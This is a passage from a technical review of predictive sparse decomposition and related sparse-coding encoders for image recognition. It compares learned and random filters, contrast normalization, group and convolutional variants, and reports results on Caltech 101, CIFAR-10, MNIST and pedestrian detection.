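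It is less clear whether stability improves recognition. The dissertation also presents an inference method that produces more stable codes than ordinary sparse coding, but Kavukcuoglu writes that measuring its effect on recognition would take more controlled experiments. Stability and recognition were measured in separate tests, stability in the 2008 video test and recognition in the Caltech 101 test.

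### Which atoms are present

A predicted code that changes little when the input changes may help a classifier, but it is unreliable as a list of the atoms in the input. Suppose two atoms, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have a dot product of 0.9, perhaps because they show the same edge at slightly different angles, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The exact code is (0.9, 0) for an input equal to $d_1$ and (0, 0.9) for an input equal to $d_2$. The simple encoder whose filters equal the atoms outputs (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). These outputs hardly change as the edge rotates, and a classifier that only needs to detect an edge at roughly this angle can work well with them. But they give both atoms nearly equal weight when only one is needed to explain the input.

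Setting small outputs to zero, as in the video test, doesn't solve this, because no fixed threshold can separate the two atoms at every contrast. SESM's shared filters have the same problem.

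## Predicted codes in object recognition, with random filters as the control

The 2008 recognition test compared predicted codes with exact ones, but not with the output of an untrained encoder. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues added that control in *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). They compared filters learned with PSD against random filters in recognition systems with one or two stages of feature extraction. In their best system, the random filters did almost as well as the learned ones.

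### One stage of the system

A stage takes a set of feature maps, which for the first stage is just the grayscale image, and applies four operations:

1. The filter bank slides its filters across the maps and computes $g_j\tanh(\sum_i k_{ij}*u_i)$ for each output map $j$. Here $u_i$ is an input map, $k_{ij}$ a filter, $g_j$ a gain and $*$ a convolution. This is PSD's encoder without biases, applied at every position.
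2. Rectification takes the absolute value of every output.
3. Local contrast normalization compares every value with its neighborhood, a 9 by 9 window that extends across all the maps.
4. Average pooling replaces small windows of each map with their averages, which makes the features less sensitive to small shifts.

The normalization has two steps. For the value $u_{ijk}$ of map $i$ at position $(j,k)$, it computes

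$$v_{ijk}=u_{ijk}-\sum_{i'pq}w_{pq}\,u_{i',\,j+p,\,k+q},\qquad y_{ijk}=\frac{v_{ijk}}{\max(c,\sigma_{jk})},$$

where the weights $w_{pq}$ follow a Gaussian curve and add up to 1 over the neighborhood. The first step subtracts the local average. The second divides by $\sigma_{jk}$, the local standard deviation, unless it is below the image's average value $c$. Without this floor, the division would amplify the noise in flat regions such as sky.

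The first stage has 64 filters of 9 by 9 pixels and produces 64 maps of 26 by 26 positions. The second stage has 256 output maps, each of which combines 16 randomly chosen maps from the first stage, so this stage needs 4,096 filters. After pooling, each output map has 4 by 4 positions. A linear classifier, logistic regression, uses the resulting 4,096 numbers to assign each image to one of the Caltech 101 classes.

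There were four training protocols. The filters were either learned with PSD or random, and they were either kept fixed while the classifier learned or fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, backpropagation adjusts the filters and the classifier together to reduce classification errors. It has no term that keeps the outputs close to a sparse code, so only the fixed PSD filters still compute the predicted codes they were trained to produce.

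### Results on Caltech 101

Jarrett and colleagues trained on 30 images per class and averaged the accuracy over five random choices of training images. These are the results for two stages with average pooling:

| Filters | All four operations | No contrast normalization | No rectification | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSD, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 32.0% |
| Random, fine-tuned | 64.7% | 59.5% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
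| PSD, fixed | 63.7% | 46.7% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Random, fixed | 62.9% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 8.8% |

With all four operations, PSD filters scored 0.8 percentage points higher than random filters, both with and without fine-tuning. The error bars are up to a point wide, so it is uncertain which filters were better. With a single stage, fixed random filters scored 53.3% and fixed PSD filters 52.2%. Adding a second stage of random filters improved accuracy by almost ten points, far more than learning the filters did.

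The choice of operations mattered much more. With fixed random filters, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 62.9% when the system included rectification and normalization. Jarrett and colleagues argue that rectification helps by preventing cancellation. A filter gives a positive output for a bright-to-dark edge and a negative one for a dark-to-bright edge, so if both occur in the same pooling window, their average is close to zero. Taking absolute values before averaging preserves the evidence of edges. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, also avoids the cancellation.

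Without contrast normalization, fixed PSD filters beat random ones by 13 points, 46.7% to 33.7%. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 47.8% and 35.1%.) With max pooling and normalization but no rectification, the lead was 18 points, 56.0% to 37.6%. So PSD learns filters that are useful for recognition, but they add little to the best system.

### Accuracy as evidence of good codes

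A random encoder isn't trained to predict the sparse codes of a learned dictionary. If it scores 62.9% in a system where PSD's encoder scores 63.7%, then the 63.7% is almost no evidence that PSD's codes are accurate, because inaccurate codes score nearly as well.

The accuracy of random filters weakens the main recognition result from 2008. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had found that predicted codes were at least as good as exact ones in a single-stage system with an accuracy of 53%. A year later, random filters reached 53.3% in a very similar system. The 2008 test therefore probably couldn't detect the difference in accuracy between predicted and exact codes, and their similar scores don't show that the encoder had captured the part of the code that matters for recognition.

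A system without contrast normalization would have been a more sensitive test, because without this step a single stage of fixed PSD filters scored 43.3% and a single stage of random filters scored 31.7%. The 2008 system probably included contrast normalization, although its different classifier makes any comparison with the 2009 systems approximate.

Even the 13-point lead without normalization is stronger evidence that the filters help than that the codes do. PSD's filters are edge detectors, which may be useful whether or not their outputs match the optimal sparse codes. Testing the codes would require comparing encoders that have similar filters but predict the codes with different accuracy, or comparing the encoder with a search that uses the same dictionary.

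The 2009 study also reports an error of 0.53% on MNIST after PSD training and fine-tuning, the lowest its authors knew of for a system trained on the original digits. The 2006 model had an error of 0.60%, a difference of seven test images. The experiment was meant to check the training procedures, and the study gives no result for the same network started from random weights, so it is unclear how much PSD contributed.

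### Why random filters work

To find out what the random filters were detecting, Jarrett and colleagues changed an image by gradient steps until it produced the strongest response in a chosen unit after pooling. For PSD filters, the result was a pattern of parallel stripes at a particular angle. Random filters also produced stripes, but they were fainter and noisier.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, proved a version of this result. They consider a unit that applies one filter $f$ at every position of an image region $x$, squares the outputs and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the region, the response can be written in terms of frequencies:

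$$p(x)=\sum_\omega|\hat f(\omega)|^2\,|\hat x(\omega)|^2 ,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat x$ are the Fourier transforms of the filter and the region, with the transform of $x$ scaled to preserve length. For a region of length 1, the values $|\hat x(\omega)|^2$ add up to 1, so the response is a weighted average of the values $|\hat f(\omega)|^2$. It is highest when all of the region's energy is at the filter's strongest frequency. The best input is therefore a set of stripes with one spacing and one angle.

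This holds for any filter whose strongest frequency isn't zero, including a random one. A random filter contains many frequencies, but one is the strongest by chance, and squaring makes it stronger relative to the others. The phase of the stripes doesn't appear in the formula, so the response stays the same when the stripes shift. Random filters followed by pooling are therefore selective for frequency and tolerant of shifts, two properties that people usually design into recognition systems.

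Real systems don't wrap their filters around the edges. Saxe and colleagues prove that without wrapping, some pattern of stripes produces a response within $4k^3\|f\|^2/n$ of the best possible, for filters $k$ pixels wide and regions $n$ pixels wide. But no input of length 1 can produce a response above $k^2\|f\|^2$, so this bound is informative only when the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. In the first stage of the 2009 system, each pooled value covers a region only twice as wide as the filter, so the gradient search is better evidence for that system than the theorem.

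Saxe and colleagues also tested the explanation by giving networks a different random filter at every position, which removes the convolution that the proof depends on. Across 11 architectures, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points on grayscale images from NORB, a collection of photographs of five kinds of object, and by 1.5 points on grayscale images from CIFAR-10. These networks were still much more accurate than a classifier on raw pixels, so frequency selectivity can explain only part of why random filters work.

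Random filters may also work partly because they preserve distances. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) summarizes a proof by Giryes and colleagues that networks with random Gaussian filters do this. If the classes are already well separated in the input, they remain so in the features, and a classifier can find the boundaries. Jarrett and colleagues also point out that many objects in Caltech 101 have distinctive textures and appear in few poses, which makes the dataset well suited to random filters.

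Random filters need contrast normalization much more than PSD filters do. One plausible reason is that random filters are less selective, so their rectified outputs mostly reflect how much contrast there is. Suppose two random filters give 10 and 11 at a high-contrast position, and 5.5 and 5 at a low-contrast one. The raw values differ mainly in overall size. Subtracting each pair's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which shows that the two positions contain different patterns. A classifier could learn this comparison itself, but that is hard with 30 images per class.

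The group's follow-up, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, gives a different account, in which normalization preserves information about the image. Jarrett and colleagues wrote it in 2011 but didn't post it until 2016. They recorded the feature maps of four photographs and adjusted random images until those images produced the same maps. With normalization, the reconstructed images looked more like the originals. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from networks with trained filters and doesn't explain why random ones should benefit more.

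### When there are more labels

Random filters stop being competitive when there are enough labeled images to learn better ones. Jarrett and colleagues showed this on NORB with up to 4,860 training images per class. Fixed random filters had about the same error as fine-tuned ones when labels were scarce, but their error stayed high as the number of labels grew, while the fine-tuned network reached 5.6% error. These experiments didn't include PSD, so they don't show whether the error with fixed PSD filters would have kept falling.

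The follow-up tested random filters on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of labeled images per class. A two-stage network with rectification, max pooling and normalization classified 47.5% of images correctly with fixed random filters and 70.5% after fine-tuning from a random start. On Caltech 101, the corresponding gap had been less than two percentage points.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found an even larger effect with an eight-layer network and about half of ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled photographs. Accuracy dropped quickly when the first one or two layers were random, and was close to chance with three or more. They suggest that random filters did well on Caltech 101 partly because the fully trained networks they were compared with were overfitting. They also warn that their network differed from the 2009 network in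 its nonlinearity and layer sizes, and that the version with three random layers failed to train at all, which better settings might fix.

Network size complicates all of these comparisons. Saxe and colleagues reached 95.2% on NORB with a single stage of random filters, slightly better than the 94.4% of the fine-tuned 2009 network. But in their experiments, training always helped when the architecture was held fixed. They recommend that researchers publish both the random-filter and trained scores to show how much of a result comes from learning. The PSD papers before 2009 don't include a random-filter score, so it's hard to say how much of their recognition accuracy came from PSD.

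### A more accurate encoder

The 2011 follow-up comes closer to testing the codes themselves, because it compares PSD's tanh encoder with one that uses a smooth shrinkage function and lateral inhibition, in which active units reduce each other's outputs before the final code. Gregor and LeCun had found that encoders of this second kind predict exact codes much better but need more computation.

These are the scores for two-stage networks after unsupervised pretraining and fine-tuning:

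| Dataset | Tanh encoder | Lateral-inhibition encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 66.2% (±1.0) | 67.8% (±0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 74.8% |

The Caltech 101 networks used pyramid pooling, which averages the last feature maps over windows of several sizes. For CIFAR-10, the first stage learned its filters on larger image regions instead of isolated patches, which avoids learning shifted copies of the same filter.

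The more accurate encoder gained 1.6 points on Caltech 101, not much more than the uncertainty, and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Kavukcuoglu's dissertation had also found no clear difference between a tanh encoder and one with shrinkage. But all four networks in the table were fine-tuned, so their final outputs were no longer trained to be sparse codes. The scores therefore show that starting from a better predictor makes little difference after supervised training, but not how useful the accurate codes were before it.

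The fixed encoders are more informative about whether more accurate codes improve recognition. With ordinary average pooling, the fixed lateral-inhibition encoder scored 60.4% on Caltech 101. The fixed tanh encoder had scored 63.7% in the 2009 study, with the same number of filters, the same connections between stages and the same pooling windows. This suggests that more accurate codes were no better for recognition, and perhaps worse. However, the two results come from different papers, and details such as the classifier's regularization may have differed.

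### Training the codes to separate classes

The follow-up also introduced discriminative PSD, which uses labels while learning the dictionary. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the search minimizes

$$E(x,y,z)=C(y,z)+\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $C$ is the loss of a linear classifier that tries to identify the label from the code. All three terms are convex in $z$, so FISTA can find the minimum. The training procedure then takes one gradient step on the dictionary, one on the classifier, and one on the encoder, which learns to predict the code that the search found. Unlike the original PSD, the search has no term that pulls the code toward the encoder's prediction.

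The encoder can't reproduce these codes exactly, however flexible it is, because the search is given the label and the encoder isn't. If the same patch can come from a chair or an airplane, the search finds a different code for each label, and regression trains the encoder to output the average of the two. Where the input contains some information about the class, the encoder can learn to emphasize it in its predicted code.

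With fixed lateral-inhibition encoders and average pooling, the discriminative term raised accuracy on Caltech 101 from 60.4% to 66.0%, close to the 66.4% from unsupervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning. With fine-tuning and pyramid pooling, discriminative PSD reached 70.6%, the paper's best result on this dataset. Discriminative PSD also gave the best result on CIFAR-10, 77.6%. So changing the target of the prediction improved recognition more than predicting the original target more accurately did.

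A much simpler method came close. Jarrett and colleagues trained a network with tanh encoders from a random start, with labels only, and added an L1 penalty on its pooled outputs. There is no dictionary, no reconstruction and no search:

| Random start, tanh encoder | Caltech 101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Supervised training with L1 penalty | 69.0% | 73.1% |

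On Caltech 101, the penalized network did better than either encoder with unsupervised pretraining. The same penalty gave only 64.3% with the lateral-inhibition encoder, which the paper attributes to trouble converging from a random start. That network also lacked pyramid pooling, but pyramid pooling added only about two points in the other comparisons.

This result suggests that part of PSD's benefit for recognition may come simply from having sparse outputs. The penalized network's outputs are sparse but don't approximate the solution of any reconstruction problem, so they have no defined amortization gap. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that complex pretraining isn't necessary unless learning on larger image regions proves helpful. On CIFAR-10, learning on larger regions raised the score of discriminative PSD from 74.4% to 77.6%.

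### The missing comparison with exact codes

Neither the 2009 study nor the follow-up ran its system with exact codes. The follow-up lists two systems that searched for sparse codes and scored higher on Caltech 101, one by Yang and colleagues (73.2%) and one by Boureau and colleagues (75.7%). But these systems computed sparse codes of SIFT descriptors, which are hand-designed summaries of the edge directions around a point, rather than of pixels, and they used much larger dictionaries. Because of these differences, their higher scores can't be attributed to the search.

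Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the encoder. One version used coordinate descent to find the sparse code. The other used the one-step encoder that Denil later analyzed, which applies a constant threshold to each atom's match to the input. Both kept negative coefficients as separate features.

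On CIFAR-10, with 1,600 atoms learned by sparse coding, the search scored 78.8% and the threshold 78.9%. On Caltech 101, with SIFT descriptors as input, the search scored 72.6% and the threshold 67.7%. Choosing the threshold separately for each input, so that exactly 20 features were active, raised the threshold's score to 70.1%, closing about half the gap.

Coates and Ng attribute the rest to the small number of labels. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the search was clearly better with few labeled images per class, but the gap nearly disappeared with many. On STL-10, which has only 100 labeled images per class in each training set, the search scored 59.0% and the other encoder 54.9%.

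These results contradict the strongest interpretation of the 2008 experiment, that predicted codes are as good as exact ones even with 30 images per class. They don't directly refute PSD, because the threshold encoder wasn't trained to predict sparse codes, and a trained encoder might have performed closer to the exact codes. But they show that the search can have a detectable benefit on Caltech 101, which the 2008 system may not have been sensitive enough to detect.

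The search's benefit also depended on the dictionary. With atoms made of random numbers, the search scored 67.2% on Caltech 101 and the threshold 66.6%, so solving the sparse coding problem exactly barely helped. With atoms copied from randomly chosen SIFT descriptors in the training images, the search scored 72.6%, as good as with a learned dictionary, and the threshold only 64.3%. The search could therefore make up for not learning the dictionary, as long as the atoms resembled the data.

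Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, report that enforcing sparsity didn't improve recognition on the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Caltech 101, with either standard or learned filters. In a later study, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues found that enforcing sparsity did help when they artificially made the features redundant. This fits with explaining away, which matters most when atoms overlap.

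## Extending the encoder to shifts, feature groups and whole images

In the models above, each atom has a fixed position within the patch, so moving an edge by a few pixels can activate different atoms. The dictionary then needs several copies of the same edge, and the code changes even though the image content hardly does. Between 2006 and 2010, LeCun's group tried three remedies. One model stored the position of each feature separately from the code, others grouped similar atoms, and convolutional PSD computed a single code for the whole image. All of these models kept a fast encoder but changed what it had to predict.

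### Separating what from where

Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, describe a patch with two sets of numbers. The code $z$ records which features are present, and the positions $u$ record where they are. The filters are smaller than the patch. The encoder slides each filter $w_i$ across the patch and keeps the strongest response and its location:

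$$F_i(x)=\max_p\,r_i(p),\qquad u_i=\arg\max_p\,r_i(p),$$

where $r_i(p)$ is the dot product of the filter with the part of the patch at position $p$. If a feature moves within the patch, $u_i$ changes but $F_i(x)$ stays the same.

The decoder needs both sets of numbers. It places each atom at the position the encoder found, multiplies it by its coefficient and adds up the results. With $T_u$ for the operation that moves an atom to position $u$, the energy is

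$$E(x,z)=\Big\|x-\sum_i\bar z_i\,T_{u_i}d_i\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|z-F(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

with $\alpha=1$. The bar stands for the Sparsifying Logistic of the 2006 model, which again makes the code sparse. For each training patch, the encoder computes $F(x)$ and $u$, and gradient descent then searches for the best $z$ while the positions stay fixed. The decoder and the encoder each take one gradient step toward that code.

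Ranzato and colleagues first tested the idea without the sparsifying step, on 17-by-17-pixel images that each contained two crossing bars. The bars could take four orientations and 25 positions. With four filters, the model learned one detector for each orientation, so its four coefficients showed which orientations were present, regardless of position. An ordinary autoencoder with four hidden units learned no bar detectors. On MNIST digits, the sparse version learned 50 pen-stroke atoms of 20 by 20 pixels, each of which it could place at 81 positions. None of these atoms was a shifted copy of another, whereas some in the 2006 model were.

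Ranzato and colleagues write that one pass through the encoder approximates the optimal code well, but they give no measurement. Their code is optimal only for the positions the encoder chose. Optimizing the positions too would mean choosing among $81^{50}$ arrangements for a digit, which is more than $10^{95}$.

The encoder can choose a wrong position because it places each feature where its filter responds most strongly, regardless of the other features. For example, in a row of five pixels, placing the atom (1, 1) at the left end and the atom (2, 1) at the right end gives the input (1, 1, 0, 2, 1). The first filter's response is 2 at the left end, where its feature is, but 3 at the right end, because the other feature is brighter. The encoder therefore puts both atoms at the right end. The search can adjust their coefficients but not their positions, so the two pixels on the left remain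 unexplained and the squared error is at least 2, whereas it would be zero with the correct positions.

Because positions are recorded, the encoder no longer has to distinguish shifted copies of an atom in the code, but it must choose the positions without explaining away. Even a perfect match between $F(x)$ and the code from the search would not rule out errors in the positions.

### Recognition with the shift-invariant features

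For recognition, Ranzato and colleagues stacked two stages of these feature extractors. They kept the learned filters but replaced the Sparsifying Logistic with a tanh function, because the nearly binary codes carried too little information for a classifier. The recognition scores therefore reflect the filters and pooling, not the sparse codes the encoder had learned to predict.

On MNIST, they trained the filters on all the digits without labels, then trained a two-layer classifier on labeled subsets. They compared this with supervised training of the whole network and with fixed random filters. The test errors were:

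| Labeled digits | Learned without labels | Fully supervised | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.18% | 10.63% | 8.51% |
| 1,000 | 3.21% | 4.48% | 4.44% |
| 5,000 | 1.52% | 1.98% | 2.63% |
| 60,000 | 0.64% | 0.62% | 0.89% |

Learning without labels helped most when labels were scarce. With only 300 labels, even random filters did better than supervised training of the whole network, which had too many weights for so few examples.

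On Caltech 101, the learned features reached 54% accuracy with 30 training images per class, and an almost identical network trained only with labels reached 20%. The supervised network classified all its training images correctly, so it was overfitting. This experiment had no random-filter control, and the group's 2009 results suggest that fixed random filters might have closed much of the gap.

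### Topographic maps

Shifts are easy to handle because a program can slide a filter across an image. For rotations and other distortions, the researchers arranged the units on a grid and trained neighboring units to respond to similar features. This arrangement is called a topographic map, and the primary visual cortex has one too.

In their 2006 paper, Ranzato and colleagues used a simple form of feature grouping. They put 400 units on a grid whose opposite edges join and added a fixed averaging step to the encoder. Each unit's prediction became a weighted average of the filter responses in the 3 by 3 block around it, with a weight of 0.23 for the center, 0.12 for the four nearest neighbors and 0.08 for the corners. A unit responds strongly only if its neighbors' filters also match the patch. After training on 12 by 12 patches of photographs, neighboring filters had similar orientations,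 positions and phases (the alignment of their light and dark stripes).

This encoder is still linear, because averaging nine filter responses is the same as applying one averaged filter. Adjacent units share six of the nine filters they average, which tends to make their predictions similar. The search can still give neighbors different coefficients, but these are harder for the encoder to predict. Ranzato and colleagues don't report how well the encoder performed.

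### A penalty on groups

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, moved the grouping from the encoder to the sparsity penalty. They call the method invariant predictive sparse decomposition (IPSD). It covers the grid with overlapping square neighborhoods $P_1,\dots,P_K$ and computes one pooled value for each:

$$v_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j\in P_i}w_j z_j^2}.$$

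The weights $w_j$ are largest at the center of the neighborhood. The loss is the PSD loss with the sum of these values in place of the L1 norm:

$$L(x,z)=\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_i+\alpha\|z-F(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The encoder is still $F(x)=G\tanh(Wx+b)$, and $\alpha$ is 1. After training, the system computes $F(x)$, pools the predicted coefficients with the formula for $v_i$, and uses the pooled values as features. In the recognition experiments, 512 units produced 128 features. The neighborhoods were 6 by 6 units and started two units apart, so each unit belonged to nine of them.

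Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when active units are in the same group than when they are in different groups. If we ignore the weights and the overlap, the penalty for two coefficients of 1 is 2 when they are in different groups, but only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, when they are in the same group. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. The group penalty therefore favors codes in which a few groups are active, with the activity spread over several units in each.

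This is also why neighboring atoms become similar. Suppose an input equals one atom. If the rest of its group is perpendicular to it, only that atom can reconstruct the input, so its coefficient is 1 and the penalty is 1. If the group contains a second copy of the atom, each copy can take a coefficient of 0.5, and the penalty falls to 0.71. Training can therefore lower the penalty by putting similar atoms in the same group. The reconstruction error keeps them from becoming identical, because the dictionary still has to represent many different patches. Since the groups overlap, the atoms change gradually across the grid.

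On photographs, the atoms became edge detectors whose orientation, position and scale varied smoothly from one unit to the next. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that the size and overlap of the neighborhoods had little effect on the kind of features learned.

### Codes that are easier to predict

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues didn't compare IPSD's predicted codes with exact ones. For that comparison, they cite the 2008 recognition results, which used the L1 penalty. But there is good reason to think the group penalty made the encoder's task easier.

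Consider again two atoms with a dot product of 0.9, now in one group, with $\lambda=0.1$ and the factor ½ in front of the reconstruction error. When the input changes from the first atom to the second, the exact codes under the two penalties are:

| Input | L1 penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First atom | (0.90, 0) | (0.68, 0.26) |
| Second atom | (0, 0.90) | (0.26, 0.68) |

The whole coefficient switches from one unit to the other under the L1 penalty, whereas under the group penalty the code moves less than half as far and the pooled value is 0.72 for both inputs.

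A simple encoder whose filters equal the atoms responds to the first atom with (1, 0.9). Scaling this response by the best possible gain leaves a squared error of 45% of the code's squared length for the L1 code, but only 13% for the group code. This encoder reasonably approximates the trained one, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that their encoder's learned filters closely matched the atoms. They also tried encoders with various thresholding functions, which performed about as well as tanh. Within an active group, the penalty pulls a coefficient toward zero less strongly as the coefficient shrinks, so the exact code has fewer zeros that a tanh encoder would fail to reproduce.

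Pooling also hides some of the remaining errors. If the encoder gives a coefficient to the wrong atom in a group, the pooled value may hardly change. For the same reason, the pooled values contain less information than the code about which atom was present.

### Tests of invariance and recognition

To test invariance, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues shifted 16 by 16 patches of photographs horizontally and measured the average change in their features over 100 patches. They repeated the test with an added rotation of 25 degrees. IPSD's features generally changed less than those of ordinary PSD or the hand-designed descriptor SIFT. SIFT was more stable for very small shifts, but its features changed considerably when a pattern moved from one of its fixed pooling windows into the next.

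IPSD's recognition accuracy on photographs was about the same as SIFT's. With a linear classifier on Caltech 101, IPSD scored 50.9%, while SIFT scored 51.2% without its rotation invariance and 45.2% with it. With a stronger classifier that compares features over several regions of the image (a spatial pyramid), IPSD scored 65.5% and SIFT about 65%. However, IPSD needed a 120 by 120 grid of features to reach this score, while SIFT needed only a 34 by 34 grid. On the smaller grid, IPSD scored 59.6%.

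The denser grid has more than twelve times as many positions, which offsets much of the encoder's time savings. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report about 4 milliseconds per descriptor, so computing the dense grid's descriptors one by one would take about a minute per image.

IPSD had a clearer advantage on MNIST, where its error was 1.0% and SIFT's was 1.5%, both with a linear classifier. A nonlinear classifier on the raw pixels had 1.4% error. On very small photographs of five kinds of animal, IPSD scored 54% and SIFT 53%, a difference of about two of the 200 test images. None of these recognition tests included ordinary PSD, so they don't show how much the groups contributed.

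### Why patch-by-patch codes are redundant

The shift-invariant and group models still learned from separate patches, but in use the encoder computes a code at every position in an image. With 9 by 9 patches, each pixel away from the border belongs to 81 overlapping patches, and each patch's code has to represent that pixel independently of the other codes.

The dictionary's shifted copies of each edge are also redundant. When the encoder slides two copies of the same edge across an image, they produce nearly the same feature map, displaced by a few pixels. In his dissertation, Kavukcuoglu suggests that this redundancy is one reason adding more PSD filters soon stopped improving recognition.

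Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, addressed this by training on large image regions. Each atom $D_i$ is now a small filter, and its coefficients form a map $z_i$ with one value for each position in the image. The loss is

$$E(x,z)=\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_i D_i*z_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1+\alpha\sum_i\|z_i-F_i(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

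where $*$ is convolution, which places a copy of the atom at every position, scaled by the coefficient there, and adds the copies. The coefficients now have to explain each pixel together, and one atom can represent the same edge anywhere in the image.

The search is much larger than before because, with 64 atoms, the code has about 64 coefficients for every pixel. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues adapted coordinate descent to this problem, storing the overlaps between every pair of atoms at every relative shift. They also had to reduce the influence of the image's border. A single position contributes to a corner pixel's reconstruction, compared with 81 for an interior pixel, so without a correction the coefficients at the border could grow much larger than the rest.

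### Smooth shrinkage

One of the two convolutional encoders was the familiar $g_i\tanh(k_i*x)$, with a filter $k_i$ and a gain $g_i$ for each map. Its outputs are rarely close to zero, while the flat section of the ordinary shrinkage function can leave filters without updates. The second encoder therefore used a smooth version of shrinkage:

$$\operatorname{sh}_{\beta,b}(s)=\operatorname{sign}(s)\Big[\tfrac1\beta\log\!\big(e^{\beta b}+e^{\beta|s|}-1\big)-b\Big].$$

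Here $s$ is the filter's response, $b$ sets the threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the function bends there. Training adjusts both $b$ and $\beta$ for each feature map. With $b=1$ and $\beta=10$, responses of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.0007, 0.07 and 1.00, compared with 0, 0 and 1 for ordinary shrinkage. The slope at zero is $e^{-\beta b}$, which is always positive. It is only 0.00005 at these settings but 0.37 at $\beta=1$, so a gentler bend gives weakly responding filters larger gradients but makes the output less sparse. As with ReLU, no separate gain is necessary.

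Kavukcuoglu doesn't report how close either encoder came to the exact codes, and plots only the total training loss, which combines the prediction error with the other two terms.

### What a small window cannot show

Even with better shrinkage, the convolutional code is harder to predict than a patch code. Each coefficient competes with every other coefficient whose atom overlaps its own. With 64 atoms of 9 by 9 pixels, a coefficient can have up to 18,495 competitors, compared with 63 in a patch model with the same number of atoms. The encoder has no connections through which competing coefficients could suppress one another.

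A convolutional encoder also lacks some of the information needed to predict the exact code. It predicts each coefficient from a 9 by 9 window, but the exact coefficient depends on neighboring ones, which in turn depend on pixels outside the window. A patch encoder, by contrast, receives all the pixels that determine the exact code.

An encoder that sees only the pixels under an atom can't always predict that atom's coefficient. For example, a single atom, (0.71, 0.71), can sit at the left, middle or right of a row of four pixels. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exact code for the input (0, 1, 1, 0) uses only the middle position, with a coefficient of 1.31. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), it uses the left and right positions, and the middle coefficient is zero. The middle window contains (1, 1) in both cases, so an encoder limited to that window has to give the same output for both, whether it uses tanh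 or any shrinkage function. If the two inputs are equally common, the output with the lowest squared error is 0.66, while the correct values are 1.31 and 0.

A larger window would help, and so would several encoding steps in which neighboring coefficients can interact. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) takes the second approach by repeating a learned convolutional version of the ISTA step. The shrinkage in this step made the codes sparse enough that training needed only the reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty.

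### More varied filters and better recognition

Both dictionaries had 128 atoms. The patch-trained one consisted mostly of edges at various positions, while the convolutional one covered orientations much more evenly. The convolutional dictionary also contained corners at various angles and center-surround filters, which respond to a spot lighter or darker than its surroundings.

These filters improved recognition on Caltech 101. The table compares the convolutional system with the patch-trained PSD system of 2009, using the tanh encoder in both:

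| System | Patch training | Convolutional training |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, fixed filters | 52.2% | 57.1% (±0.6) |
| One stage, fine-tuned | 54.2% | 57.6% (±0.4) |
| Two stages, fixed filters | 63.7% | 65.3% (±0.9) |
| Two stages, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 66.3% (±1.5) |

Convolutional training helped most for a single stage with fixed filters, where it raised the score by almost five points. Patch-trained PSD filters had done no better there than random filters, which scored 53.3%, so convolutional training put the learned filters ahead. Fine-tuning reduced the gain. Kavukcuoglu suggests that supervised training also works on whole images and so removes some of the redundancy from patch-trained filters.

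The improvement probably came from the filters rather than from more accurate codes. The exact codes had become harder to predict, and the shrinkage encoder, designed to predict them better, was no better than the tanh encoder for recognition.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also tested convolutional PSD on pedestrian detection, using the INRIA dataset of street photographs. They trained a two-stage network with 32 filters in the first stage and 64 in the second, each 7 by 7 pixels. One version started from convolutional PSD and another from random weights, and both were fine-tuned with labels. At one false alarm per image, the version that started from PSD missed 11.5% of pedestrians, compared with 14.8% for the version that started from random weights. The best published system missed 8.7%, but the leading systems had advantages such as color and higher resolution.

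Collecting difficult negative examples mattered more than the starting weights. The PSD network initially missed 23.6% of pedestrians. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues repeatedly added its worst false alarms to the training set, and the miss rate fell to 11.5% after four rounds. They report no repeated runs for either network, so the size of PSD's advantage is uncertain. *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning* (2012) later used convolutional sparse pretraining in a system competitive with the best on all the major pedestrian benchmarks. The system's filters, trained on the INRIA images, again included corners and junctions as well as edges.

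## Learned iterative encoders: what a few more steps buy

PSD's encoder and its convolutional versions compute each coefficient independently of the others. Gregor and LeCun objected in 2010 that the tanh function makes it hard to output values near zero, and that a single layer of filters cannot perform explaining away. Their own encoders add a few steps in which active units can suppress one another.

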